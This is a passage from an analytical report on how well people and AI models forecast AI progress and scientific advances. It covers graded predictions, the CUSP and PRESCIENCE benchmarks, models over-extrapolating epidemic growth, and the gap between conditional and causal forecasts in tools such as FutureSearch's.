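*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a forecast made in January 2026, when the longest time horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year, but Cotra raised this to 24 in case the recent speed-up was real, with a likely range of 15 to 40. Within two months METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. That judgment may have been hasty, since METR published a figure of up to 27 hours in November, which is close to Cotra's 24, although METR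 measured it on harder tasks.

Todd's other mistake was reading an S-curve as a straight line. FrontierMath shows how large the resulting error can be. Scores rose from 2% to 40.7% during 2025. Extending that rise in a straight line for nine months gives 70%, while extending the log-odds gives 91%, much closer to the actual 94%. But the choice of curve makes little difference if the starting point understates the rate of progress. A forecaster who started the trend from o3's 24% would have got about 55% by either method.

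### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes with many figures how AI might develop until the end of 2027. In it, AI takes over programming completely and then advances to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each measurable prediction, they calculated the pace of real progress relative to the scenario, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast.

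AI 2027 predicted faster progress than has occurred. In February 2026, its authors put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, with more data, their preliminary figure was about 75%. Scores on SWE-bench Verified reached 74.5% in mid-2025, below the predicted 85%, and OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion months later than predicted. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. Most of the scenario's descriptions of AI agents proved accurate.

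The grade depends a lot on the method. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories first, which gave a grade of 58% to 66%. Averaging all the predictions directly would have given 75%, and taking the median would have given 84%. Progress on time horizons could count as 104% or 66% of the predicted pace, because the graph published with the scenario contained an error and did not match its authors' model.

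At 65% of the predicted pace, the events predicted for 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and at 75%, from roughly August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, so in February they estimated mid-2028 to mid-2030 instead. Todd points out that the scenario described the course its authors thought most likely, which was earlier than their median. Slower progress than the scenario is therefore roughly what they expected.

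*AI 2027* is much less accurate when compared with figures for real work. Naam calculated that the scenario's time horizon, at an 80% success rate, was 111 times as long as the one OpenAI reported for work inside the company.

### The Millennium Prize Problems

The largest errors were in mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems, and by the start of 2026 mathematicians had solved only one. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate was that AI would not solve an open problem of this kind until about 2054.

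Other forecasts were less extreme but still too low:

- In March 2025 the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt made a bet against AI being able to write a paper worthy of a prestigious journal. Litt has since conceded, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*.
- In August and September 2025 LEAP asked how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or help substantially, by 2030. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) covers the answers of 277 experts and 58 superforecasters. The median was about 20% in both groups.
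- Todd gave a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027.
- In the summer of 2026, Alexander reports, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance of a solution that year.

The solution to the Navier–Stokes prize problem came on 8 September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is to determine whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can ever break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. About 10,000 AI agents had worked on the problem for 88 hours. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the proof had passed a formal check in Lean, a programming language for verifying mathematics.

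On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked on the proof with one of the company's AI models for about six weeks. The proof was 17 million lines of code, and within a day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

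A single surprise doesn't prove that a 5% forecast was bad, since such events should happen one time in twenty. But forecasters seem to have learned little from the first solution. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on open problems, and *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) describes the Riemann proof as a huge surprise even after that. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that one week before the proof, forecasters still expected it in 2035. AI forecasters gave no better warning than people did, and a government that consulted either in the summer would have heard that the event was very unlikely, a few weeks before it happened.

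The best-timed warning came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said at the start of 2025 that the company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium Prize Problem. A rival solved one about two months after that period ended. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland says his forecast on the question depended largely on whether he believed Hassabis. He settled on a 40% chance for 2030, about twice the panel's median.

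The wording of LEAP's question also lowered the forecasts. A solution counts only once the Clay institute accepts it, which requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Mayland therefore gave only a 2% chance for 2027. That was a sound answer to the question as written and will probably prove right, but it would have badly misled a reader who took it as a forecast of what AI could do. The question could resolve to "no" even for 2030. The institute took seven years to approve the solution to the Poincaré conjecture, and Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that OpenAI does not intend to seek the prize.

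### Forecasts that came too early

Some well-known predictions have instead overestimated progress. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public claims and had graded five by September 2026. The prediction that AI would win Olympiad gold in 2025 was correct. The four misses were Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Geoffrey Hinton's that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021.

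The ledger covers a small sample of the most prominent claims and grades each as a hit or a miss, so a forecast that is six months too early counts the same as one that is decades too early. Company leaders can therefore miss most of their dates, as they did in the ledger, and still come closer than other groups, as Todd found. They also have products to sell and see unreleased models, so outsiders can't easily tell whether an optimistic date reflects salesmanship or inside knowledge.

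How accurate a forecast looks also depends on when it is graded. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) noted in August 2025 that there had been good arguments for expecting time horizons of eight hours by then. Those arguments looked wrong because GPT-5 had just reached a little over two hours. Within seven months, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours.

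Experts have not always underestimated AI progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at a 2016 survey in which 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and judged that after six years their forecasts were, on the whole, "just right". Overconfidence is a more general problem. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answer. On one question about programming contests, he pointed out, their ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half of them could be right whatever happened.

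### How many separate mistakes?

Forecasters have often underestimated AI progress, but many of these errors share a cause. If a new training method improves reasoning, scores in mathematics, programming and cybersecurity all rise together, and a forecaster who didn't foresee the method will be wrong about all of them. The four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament show how much this matters. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, which would reflect very badly on the forecasts. The actual chance lies between that figure and 2.3%, or about 1 in 43, which is what it would be if the outcomes were as strongly correlated as the probabilities allow.

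Alexander reports that some experts do not think AI progress poses any special problem for forecasters. The record since 2022 may amount to only a few independent surprises, such as the success of larger language models, then of reasoning models, then of AI in research mathematics. Forecasters would be unwise to conclude from so few surprises that forecasts will always be too low, or to move every predicted date earlier. If progress then slowed, everyone who had made that correction would overestimate it.

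### Politics may now matter more

Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that a good record of predicting AI capabilities is becoming less useful. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* correctly predicted chatbots, models that write out their reasoning, and AI agents. It was mostly wrong about politics and culture, predicting a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological camps. *AI 2027* also wrongly predicted that China would bring its AI laboratories together by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete.

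Nardo thinks the course of AI will increasingly depend on questions such as whether the United States and China negotiate, or whether job losses cause a populist backlash. Nobody can answer these by extending a trend line. The evidence comes mainly from two scenarios that share an author, though the AI Digest's respondents also overestimated public concern. Nardo's questions concern events years away, much further ahead than those in the tests on which AI forecasters have matched skilled people.

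## Can AI systems predict advances in science and in AI?

AI systems have been much worse at predicting particular scientific advances than at forecasting the public events in tournaments. In a test covering eight scientific fields, leading models could often identify the method behind a future result. However, they could not tell which results researchers would achieve, and they expected most results to come later than they did. But when models continue a fast-growing series of numbers, the more capable ones tend to overshoot by more. Both errors could affect forecasts of AI capabilities, though most of the evidence for them comes from other subjects.

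### A test on 4,760 scientific advances

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CUSP, a test built from 4,760 results published between January 2024 and March 2026. Most come from the journals *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and about a quarter concern AI. A language model turned each result's summary into up to four kinds of question, and a second model removed faulty questions.

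One result, from December 2025, was a type of drug that strengthens the pain relief of morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening side effects on breathing and the heart. The questions about it were:

- **Whether:** Would anyone show this by December 2025? GPT-5.4 answered no, because such a narrow claim had a low base rate.
- **How:** Which of four mechanisms was most likely to achieve it? GPT-5.4 chose the wrong one.
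- **Method:** What concrete method could solve the problem? Another model marked the answer out of 10.
- **When:** In which month would it happen? GPT-5.4 said November 2029, almost four years too late.

These are the results for advances that came after each model's training data ended:

| Model | Right mechanism (chance 25%) | Right on yes/no (chance 50%) | Own method, out of 10 | Median date error |
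|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79.2% | 49.1% | 5.0 | 6.5 months late |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 52.6% | 4.0 | 13 months late |
| DeepSeek R1 | 58.9% | 48.0% | 4.2 | 10 months late |
| GPT-4o | 53.0% | 51.9% | 3.3 | 26 months late |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 46.6% | 52.6% | 3.9 | 12 months late |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.4% | 45.3% | 3.5 | 4 months late |

GPT-5.4 was the newest of the six models tested. Nobody appears to have published CUSP results for the stronger models released since, so the published results may understate what AI systems can do now. Scores for picking the mechanism rose a lot between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, but yes/no scores did not.

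The mechanism questions are easier than real forecasting because they state that the advance will happen and include the right answer among the options. When GPT-5.4 had to propose its own method, it scored 6.2 out of 10 for technical detail, up from 2.9 for GPT-4o, but only 3.3 for matching what the researchers actually did, up from 2.2. Newer models therefore write much more detailed plans but are not much better at anticipating the real one, so a detailed account of how a breakthrough will happen is weak evidence that it will. The scores are rough, since their correlation with human experts' scores was only 0.34.

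### Why the yes/no scores were so low

For many of the real results in the yes/no questions, Wu and colleagues added an altered version that counted as false. One paper reported a thin film that blocks about 70 decibels of electromagnetic interference at a thickness of one micrometre, and the altered question raised the figure to 75. A model's score is the average of its accuracy on real and altered claims, so a model that can't tell 70 from 75 will get about 50%, however well it predicts whether such films will be developed. GPT-5.4 answered yes to about 64% of the real claims and 60% of the altered ones. Llama 3.3 answered yes to more than 90% of both.

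Some of the altered claims may be true, because a claim counted as false if the paper's summary did not support it. One paper gave a general theory of how metal catalysts interact with the material beneath them. The altered question asked whether a study would show this for particles smaller than two nanometres, a size that does not appear in the summary. GPT-5.4 found the paper online and answered yes, which was marked wrong.

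Wu and colleagues also ran a control experiment on 500 of the events, in which the models could search the web without restriction and find the published papers. GPT-5.4 then picked the right mechanism 96% of the time but answered only 60% of the yes/no questions correctly. A low score on the yes/no questions is therefore weak evidence of poor foresight, since a model can score low even when it can look up the answers. However, GPT-4o reached 78% with the same access, so the questions are not impossible to answer.

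Models did better on yes/no questions about AI benchmarks, averaging 64%. These questions concern a score on a named test, so they are clearer and a model can extend a trend to answer them. But there were only about 59 of them, and benchmarks were the best of many AI subfields, so luck probably accounts for some of the difference.

### Did the models lack knowledge?

The control experiment had a second purpose, which was to find out whether the models lacked background knowledge or failed to use it. Besides unrestricted search, Wu and colleagues tried no search at all and search limited to pages from before the model's training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. They marked dates with the formula

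date score = e^(−0.1*d*)

where *d* is the error in months. An exact answer scores 1, and an answer that is a year off scores 0.30. GPT-5.4's results on the 123 events after its cutoff were:

| Question | No search | Older pages only | Unrestricted search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | 82% | 77% | 92% |
| Yes/no | 53% | 49% | 55% |
| Date score | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.75 |

Older pages slightly improved GPT-5.4's predicted dates and the scores for the methods it proposed (from 5.1 to 5.3 out of 10). They did not help with the mechanism or yes/no questions, so missing background knowledge was probably not the model's main problem. Wu and colleagues call the difference between the last two columns the "forecasting gap". No forecaster could close all of it, because unrestricted search can find the paper itself with its date.

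People given the same evidence as GPT-4o on 100 AI-related events got 73% of the yes/no questions right, against 52.5% for GPT-4o, and 67% of the mechanism questions, against 40%. This suggests that the questions can be answered from the evidence. But many of the events had already happened when the people took part, and although they had to skip any they recognised, they may have half-remembered others. GPT-4o is also an old model. GPT-5.4 picked the right mechanism in 82% of all CUSP's AI questions, though that is a different and larger set.

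### Are the predicted dates really too late?

All six models predicted that advances would come later than they did, but the test makes this error look larger than it is. The test includes only advances that had happened by March 2026. GPT-5.4's training data ends in August 2025, so every later advance in the test came within about seven months of that cutoff. A forecast could therefore be at most a few months early but many years late. Suppose a forecaster predicts dates for a hundred possible advances and is as likely to be early as late. A test held before many of them have happened will include mostly those that came sooner than predicted, so the forecaster's predictions will look too late.

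Llama 3.3's small error is also misleading. Its answers clustered around the middle of 2025, which happened to be near the dates of many of the advances. Wu and colleagues found that always guessing the average publication date would have beaten every model, although no forecaster could have known that average in advance.

Models predicted the dates of AI advances much more accurately than those of advances in other fields. GPT-5.4's date score was 0.47 for AI, the score it would get if every prediction were seven or eight months off, compared with 0.19 for biology and 0.12 for chemistry. Part of the bias towards late dates is probably real, because people and AI forecasters have made the same mistake on questions whose answers nobody yet knew, such as the chance that a Millennium Prize Problem would be solved in 2026.

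### Scoring the Time Capsule

CUSP also has a "Time Capsule" of questions about events after April 2026, which avoids selecting only advances that have already happened. One question was when the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of how well AI agents use a computer, would rise from 79.6% to 83%. All six models predicted dates later than May 2026, when Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4%.

The models also forecast the best score in October 2026 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in many subjects. The record in April was 56.8% without tools such as web search. DeepSeek R1 predicted 59%, GPT-OSS-20B 68%, and the other four 62% or 63%. AnotherWrapper's public leaderboard, *Humanity's Last Exam (No Tools)* (2026), listed a best score of 59% on 20 August, by Claude Mythos 5. If that was still the record in October, five of the six forecasts were too high.

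That result is provisional because the leaderboard had scores for only five models, and stronger models may have raised the record since. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports record results in science and computer use, including 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath. A third set of forecasts, for a science test called GPQA Diamond, was too easy to be informative. The record was already 94.6%, and every model predicted between 95.2% and 96.5%.

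So far the Time Capsule gives one clear case of expecting progress too late and one probable case of expecting too much progress. Two cases are too few to show a bias either way.

### Predicting what researchers will do next

A planner may care more about where a field is heading than about one result. *PRESCIENCE* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models can predict this, using about 98,000 AI papers from October 2023 to September 2025. In the main task, a model read summaries of the earlier papers that most influenced a future paper, then wrote the future paper's title and summary. Another model rated how similar these were to the real paper on a scale from 1 to 10.

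| What the rating compared with the real paper | Average rating |
|---|---|
| A random paper from the same broad field | 1.27 |
| One of the influential earlier papers, copied out | 4.31 |
| GPT-5's prediction | 5.64 |
| Prediction by a GPT-5 agent that could search the earlier literature | 5.86 |
| A paraphrase of the real summary | 10.00 |

GPT-5 scored only 1.3 points higher than copying out an earlier paper would have. Some individual predictions were very good. For example, the agent scored 9 for anticipating a paper on how a language model's internal activity shows that a question has no answer in the text.

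Even these scores relied heavily on telling the systems which earlier papers would matter, which a real forecaster does not know. When systems had to work that out from the authors' names and past work, the best ranking scored 0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Forecasts of which topics would grow were also weak. The best method explained 17% of the variation in how topics' shares of papers changed, barely more than the 15% explained by extending each topic's past trend in a straight line. Those were simple statistical methods, so a language model might do better.

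Ajith and colleagues then simulated a year of AI research. The software chose teams of authors and the earlier papers they would build on, and GPT-5 wrote the new papers, which later teams could build on in turn. The simulated papers were less varied than the real ones and grew more alike as the year went on. *PreScience* (2026), an account of the project by Ai2, the institute that led it, traces the problem to the writing step, since the simulated teams and reading lists were more varied than real ones. It also reports that the papers that later drew the most citations were the hardest to predict. So a ministry that used one model to imagine the next year of AI research would get a narrow range of ideas and might well miss the most important ones.

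A vague prediction can also score well. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models to propose up to five ideas for each of 52 topics at different dates, then checked the ideas against later papers. Two small Qwen2.5 models scored higher than GPT-4.1, while the newer Qwen3.5 scored lower. The Qwen2.5 ideas were broader and so easier to match with a later paper, but Li and colleagues could not tell how much of the lead this explained.

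### Predicting experiments and benchmark scores

Laboratories would benefit from predicting which experiments will work before paying for them. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could choose which of two research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. For example, a model might have to choose which of two methods would be more successful at getting a chatbot to break its rules. OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than guessing, even with software that retrieved related papers. The paper attributes this to how the models were used, and argues that they could outdo human experts with suitable preparation. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) followed this up by training small models on pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. Those ideas had already worked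 well enough for someone to publish them, so choosing between them is a different task from predicting which new ideas will fail.

Models appear much better at predicting how existing AI systems will score. Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, gave three recent models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon) a description of an AI system and eight sample questions from a benchmark. The models estimated what share of the benchmark's questions the system would get right. Their estimates ranked the better of two systems higher 77 to 80% of the time, compared with 64% for assuming that the newer system is better.

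Most of this is knowledge of the past. Claude did almost equally well when it saw only the system's name with the sample questions (81.7% of pairs, compared with 82.0% for the full description). The systems in that comparison all came out before the models' training data ended, so the models could have read about them. Shan and colleagues checked what happens after that date:

- For 44 newer systems, Claude was right on 8 percentage points more pairs than the release-date rule. But this came from ranking Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems above other companies'. Within either group, it did no better than the rule.
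- On eight benchmarks released after its training cutoff, its lead was 2 points, with a margin of error that included zero.
- GPT-4.1, an older model, beat the rule by 21 points on systems from before its cutoff and trailed it by 4 points on later ones.

Newer systems are also harder to rank with other methods. A statistical formula based on names, developers and release dates lost about as much accuracy on them as Claude did. Published scores on other benchmarks were the best guide to the newer systems, ordering 83% of pairs correctly.

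On older benchmarks, the estimates were about as accurate as scores from testing a system on four to eight questions. That is useful before any testing, but anyone with access to a system can quickly do better. The models were also far better at estimating which systems were strong than which questions were hard. On four of five large benchmarks, Claude's estimates explained 69 to 91% of the differences between systems but only 7 to 42% of the differences between questions. The models are therefore much less help in predicting which tasks the next system will manage, which regulators need to know.

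### How to score a whole distribution

Forecasts of quantities, such as next year's time horizon, need a different score from yes/no forecasts. A forecaster can give a whole distribution, with a probability for every range of outcomes. The usual measure of its accuracy is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*z*) − **1**[*z* ≥ *y*])² d*z*

Here *y* is the actual outcome and *F*(*z*) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be *z* or less. The term **1**[*z* ≥ *y*] is 1 when *z* is at least *y* and 0 otherwise. For each value of *z*, the squared difference between *F*(*z*) and **1**[*z* ≥ *y*] is the Brier score for the question "Will the outcome be *z* or less?" The CRPS adds up these Brier scores over all values of *z*. A lower CRPS is better, and it is in the same units as the outcome.

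Suppose two forecasters predict daily cases in an epidemic, and the outcome is 100. Forecaster A gave a 50% chance of 100 cases and a 50% chance of 1,000. Forecaster B gave a 60% chance of 100 and a 40% chance of 10,000.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score for "more than 500 cases?" | 0.5² = 0.25 | 0.4² = 0.16 |
| CRPS | 0.5² × 900 = 225 | 0.4² × 9,900 = 1,584 |

B scores better on the yes/no question because it gave a lower probability to an event that didn't happen. But B's high estimate was much further from the truth, and a hospital that prepared for it would have wasted far more money. The yes/no score doesn't measure how far above 500 the estimate was.

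### When more capable models forecast worse

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that real models can differ in the same way as A and B. They first noticed it in a simulated strategy game and then looked for the cause with artificial epidemics. In their epidemic model,

new infections per day = *β* × *S* × *I* ÷ *N*

where *S* is the number of people who can still catch the disease, *I* the number infected, *N* the population and *β* how easily the disease spreads. While almost everyone can still catch it, infections grow exponentially. Between day 70 and day 149, a public-health measure cuts *β* by 30 to 70%, and cases soon peak and fall.

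The language models received the first 60 days as a list of numbers, with no hint that the numbers described a disease. They forecast cases up to 210 days ahead, giving five percentiles from the 10th to the 90th. Merrill and colleagues ranked the models by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, and correlated this ranking with their ranking by CRPS. A correlation of +1 would mean that the more capable model always forecast better, and −1 that it always forecast worse.

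The correlation between capability and performance was −0.62 across 27 models (95% confidence interval −0.83 to −0.26). This is called inverse scaling, because performance usually improves with capability. In a control experiment, the numbers rose in a straight line before a similar drop, and the correlation was +0.61 (0.30 to 0.82), but an appendix to the paper describes the control as showing no correlation. On either account, the more capable models did worse when the drop followed accelerating growth, and the drop alone does not explain why.

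More capable models were better at spotting the exponential growth and raised their 90th percentile to follow it, but left their 10th percentile almost unchanged. When cases fell, the 90th percentile was far above the outcome, and the error grew with each extra month of extrapolation. Merrill and colleagues also compared versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that a larger size and the training that turns a raw model into an assistant each made the problem worse.

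### Measles, house prices and hyperinflation

The best real-world evidence comes from measles in the United States before the vaccine. Merrill and colleagues used all 1,339 state outbreaks with enough data from the 35 seasons between 1928 and 1962, regardless of severity. They gave the models 12 weeks of case counts. More capable models forecast more accurately two weeks ahead (a correlation of +0.64) but less accurately 16 weeks ahead (−0.42).

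Yes/no scores would have hidden this. When Merrill and colleagues turned the same 16-week forecasts into answers to yes/no questions, such as whether cases would pass a certain threshold, more capable models had better Brier scores at all nine thresholds tried. Benchmarks such as ForecastBench, which supplied much of the evidence that AI has caught up with superforecasters, use only yes/no questions and so could not have detected the problem.

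The pattern also appeared in Covid-19 cases, American house prices before the 2008 crash and prices during hyperinflation. The researchers chose those examples because the growth had ended, so we can't tell from them how often models fail this way. The pattern did not appear for influenza, which grows less explosively.

Telling the models what the numbers meant sometimes helped. On measles, one sentence saying that the data described a communicable disease raised the 20-week correlation from −0.50 to −0.08. On Covid-19, naming the country and start date turned the correlation positive. On hyperinflation, naming the subject made no difference, although the models could identify the crises when asked. When forecasting Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might stabilise them but still followed the trend, and its central estimates were about seven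 million times too high.

These correlations come from fewer than 30 models, several of them closely related, and the most capable was Claude Opus 4.6. Without the three Mistral models, the 16-week measles correlation weakened to −0.20, which could easily be chance. The correlation remained negative when the researchers kept only one model from each family. They ran most models with step-by-step reasoning turned down, but turning it up for three of the strongest made little difference on a smaller set of measles data.

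### Too late and too far

The same model could easily predict breakthroughs too late and also extend growth too far, because the two tests gave models different information. In CUSP, models read a description of a specific result that nobody had yet achieved, and GPT-5.4 gave the narrowness of the claim as a reason it was unlikely to come true soon. In the epidemic experiments, models saw numbers that were already rising fast, and the obvious continuation was more growth.

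The choice of cases exaggerates the contrast. CUSP's dated questions include only advances that happened, while the artificial epidemics all turned downwards. A forecaster with no overall bias would tend to look too slow on the first set and too fast on the second.

The measles forecasts included both underestimates and overshoots. At 16 weeks, the actual number of cases should have been below a model's 90th percentile about 90% of the time. On average across the models, it was below it only 21% of the time, so most forecasts were too low. Raising the upper estimate therefore often improved the forecast. But the CRPS is measured in cases, so a few enormous overshoots can outweigh many smaller underestimates.

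The wording of a question about AI capabilities could determine which kind of error the forecast contains. If an official asks when an AI system will be able to audit a company's accounts unaided, the forecaster has to judge a description of the capability and may predict too late a date. Suppose it predicts 12 months and that is 6.5 months too late, an error the size of GPT-5.4's median in CUSP. The capability would then arrive in 5.5 months, and a regulator that started at once but needed nine months to make a rule would finish 3.5 months after that.

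If the official instead supplies METR's time horizons and asks for a forecast of the next two years, the forecaster may extend the curve too far. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, a doubling time of 3.6 months gives about 2,700 hours by November 2028. If the doubling time lengthened to seven months after the first year, the result would be about 900 hours. If the question were only whether the time horizon will pass 160 hours by November 2028, the answer would be yes in both cases, and a forecaster who had missed the slowdown would still get a good score.

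Neither study tests these situations directly. CUSP includes only 59 records from AI leaderboards, and Merrill and colleagues did not ask for forecasts of AI progress. Since 2022, extending the fastest recent trend has been one of the best ways to predict AI progress, so a model that tends to do this would probably have forecast better than most people. The tendency would reduce its accuracy only if progress slowed. Researchers could test for both errors by giving AI forecasters the same capability question as a written description and as a series of past measurements, and scoring the forecasts from the measurements with the CRPS.

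## Can AI forecasters say what would follow from a decision?

AI forecasters can estimate the probability of an outcome under each option a decision-maker has, but nobody has yet shown that the differences between those probabilities are accurate. A ministry considering an AI safety rule needs to know the chance of an AI incident and how much the rule would change it. A forecaster can estimate that chance correctly and still be badly wrong about the rule's effect.

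### Why conditional forecasts can mislead

A conditional forecast is the probability of an outcome given that another event happens. A causal forecast is the probability of the outcome if someone deliberately makes that event happen. The two differ when the things that lead to the event also affect the outcome.

Suppose AI progress over the next two years will be either fast or slow, with equal chance. Fast progress is more dangerous, and it also makes the government more likely to adopt a safety rule:

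| | Fast progress | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the government adopts the rule | 80% | 20% |
| Risk of an incident without the rule | 40% | 10% |
| Risk of an incident with the rule | 30% | 5% |

The rule lowers the risk at either speed. But adoption is also a sign that progress is fast. A forecaster who learns that the government has adopted the rule should put the chance of fast progress at 80%, and one who learns that it hasn't should put it at 20%. The conditional forecasts are therefore

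P(incident | rule) = 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 25%

P(incident | no rule) = 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 16%

Read as effects, these figures make the rule look harmful. But if the rule doesn't change the speed of progress, the chance of fast progress stays at 50% whatever the government chooses. The causal forecasts are

P(incident | government chooses the rule) = 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 17.5%

P(incident | government chooses no rule) = 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 25%

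Choosing the rule lowers the risk by 7.5 percentage points. Both pairs of forecasts are correct. An insurer setting prices after the government has acted should use the conditional pair, and the government should use the causal pair.

The same distortion can make a useful rule appear to have no effect. If the chances of adoption were 64% and 36% instead of 80% and 20%, both conditional forecasts would be about 21%.

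FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* reports that a staff member asked Claude Opus 5 how likely AI was to cause more than $1 billion in damage, with and without a US law pausing the training of the most advanced models before the end of 2026. The model answered about 62% with the law and 8% without it. It gave the law only a 1.5% chance of passing, and reasoned that Congress would act so quickly only after a severe shock, which could also cause the damage. FutureSearch considers this a sound answer to the wrong question. A policymaker who saw only the two percentages could easily conclude that a pause would make such damage about eight times as likely.

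### Ways to remove the distortion

Forecasting researchers told Alexander that a forecaster can build a causal forecast from many conditional ones. In the example above, the forecaster would compare the risk with and without the rule separately for fast and slow progress, then average the results, weighted by the original 50–50 odds. Ten such yes/no factors produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team but manageable for software. Alexander reports that at least one company tries something like this, but that no study has measured how well it works.

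The method depends on choosing the right factors. If the forecaster leaves out something that affects both the decision and the outcome, some of the distortion remains. Including something that the decision changes is also a mistake. For example, if the safety rule works by making laboratories test their models more, comparing only cases with the same amount of testing would remove the benefit from the calculation.

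Another remedy is to make some decisions at random. In a forum comment, vin quotes the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that an organisation randomly reject about 5% of the changes it would otherwise adopt. In the safety-rule example, the government mostly wants the rule when progress is fast, so the risk after a random rejection would be 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 34%. The risk when the rule goes ahead is 25%. The 9-point difference is the rule's real benefit in the situations where the government would want it. But the government would have to reject one in twenty of the rules it thought worthwhile.

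### How FutureSearch forecasts each branch

FutureSearch sells one tool for conditional forecasts and another for causal ones. According to its *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, the conditional tool forecasts the outcome twice, once assuming the condition holds and once assuming it doesn't. It makes both forecasts together and gives one explanation for both. If it made them in separate runs, the gap between them would be partly due to chance.

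One of the company's examples asks when the United States would lift a restriction on an AI model. A single forecast gives a wide range of dates because the timing depends on why the government imposed the restriction. The range narrows if the forecaster assumes either that the government made an honest mistake or that there was a real risk of foreign access.

FutureSearch advises users that if the forecasts for the two branches are nearly the same, the condition has no bearing on the outcome. That is reasonable for someone who only wants a prediction, but it would be a mistake for someone choosing a policy, as in the version of the safety-rule example where both forecasts are 21%. Working on the branches together makes the forecasts consistent, but it does not make a conditional forecast causal.

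The second tool is for choices the user controls. FutureSearch's *Decision* uses the example of a funder deciding whether to give a laboratory nothing, $300,000 or $2 million. The forecaster researches all three options together and, for each one, gives the probability that the laboratory will publish its study before 2028. The forecaster is instructed to imagine advising someone who will decide soon, and to count every consequence of the decision, including how other people react. It must not treat the choice as a clue about the state of the world.

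Users can replace these assumptions with their own. For example, a grant might attract other funders or cause them to withdraw, but a user who wants only the direct effect of the money can tell the forecaster to assume that no other funder steps in.

FutureSearch's approach requires that a specific person is making the decision and supplies the background, and that the decision is coming soon and is hard to reverse. When any of these four conditions is missing, the forecaster tends to reason about how the decision came about instead of what it would do. Grants usually meet all four. A law passed by a legislature isn't one specific person's decision and often isn't hard to reverse, and FutureSearch says it has not fixed the pause example.

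The tool can also estimate the effects of choices that the decision-maker couldn't make. FutureSearch used it to forecast how replacing Mark Zuckerberg would affect Meta's share price, although he controls about 61% of the votes and the board cannot remove him. The causal forecast assumes only that someone else takes over, whereas a conditional forecast would also have to account for the upheaval that made Zuckerberg lose control.

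FutureSearch has published a record of its ordinary forecasts, but not a test of its causal ones. It trusts the causal forecasts because, it says, the forecaster's reasoning appears as good as a great human adviser's. That is weak evidence, since a model could identify the right mechanism and still greatly misjudge the size of the effect.

### Are AI forecasters good at conditional questions?

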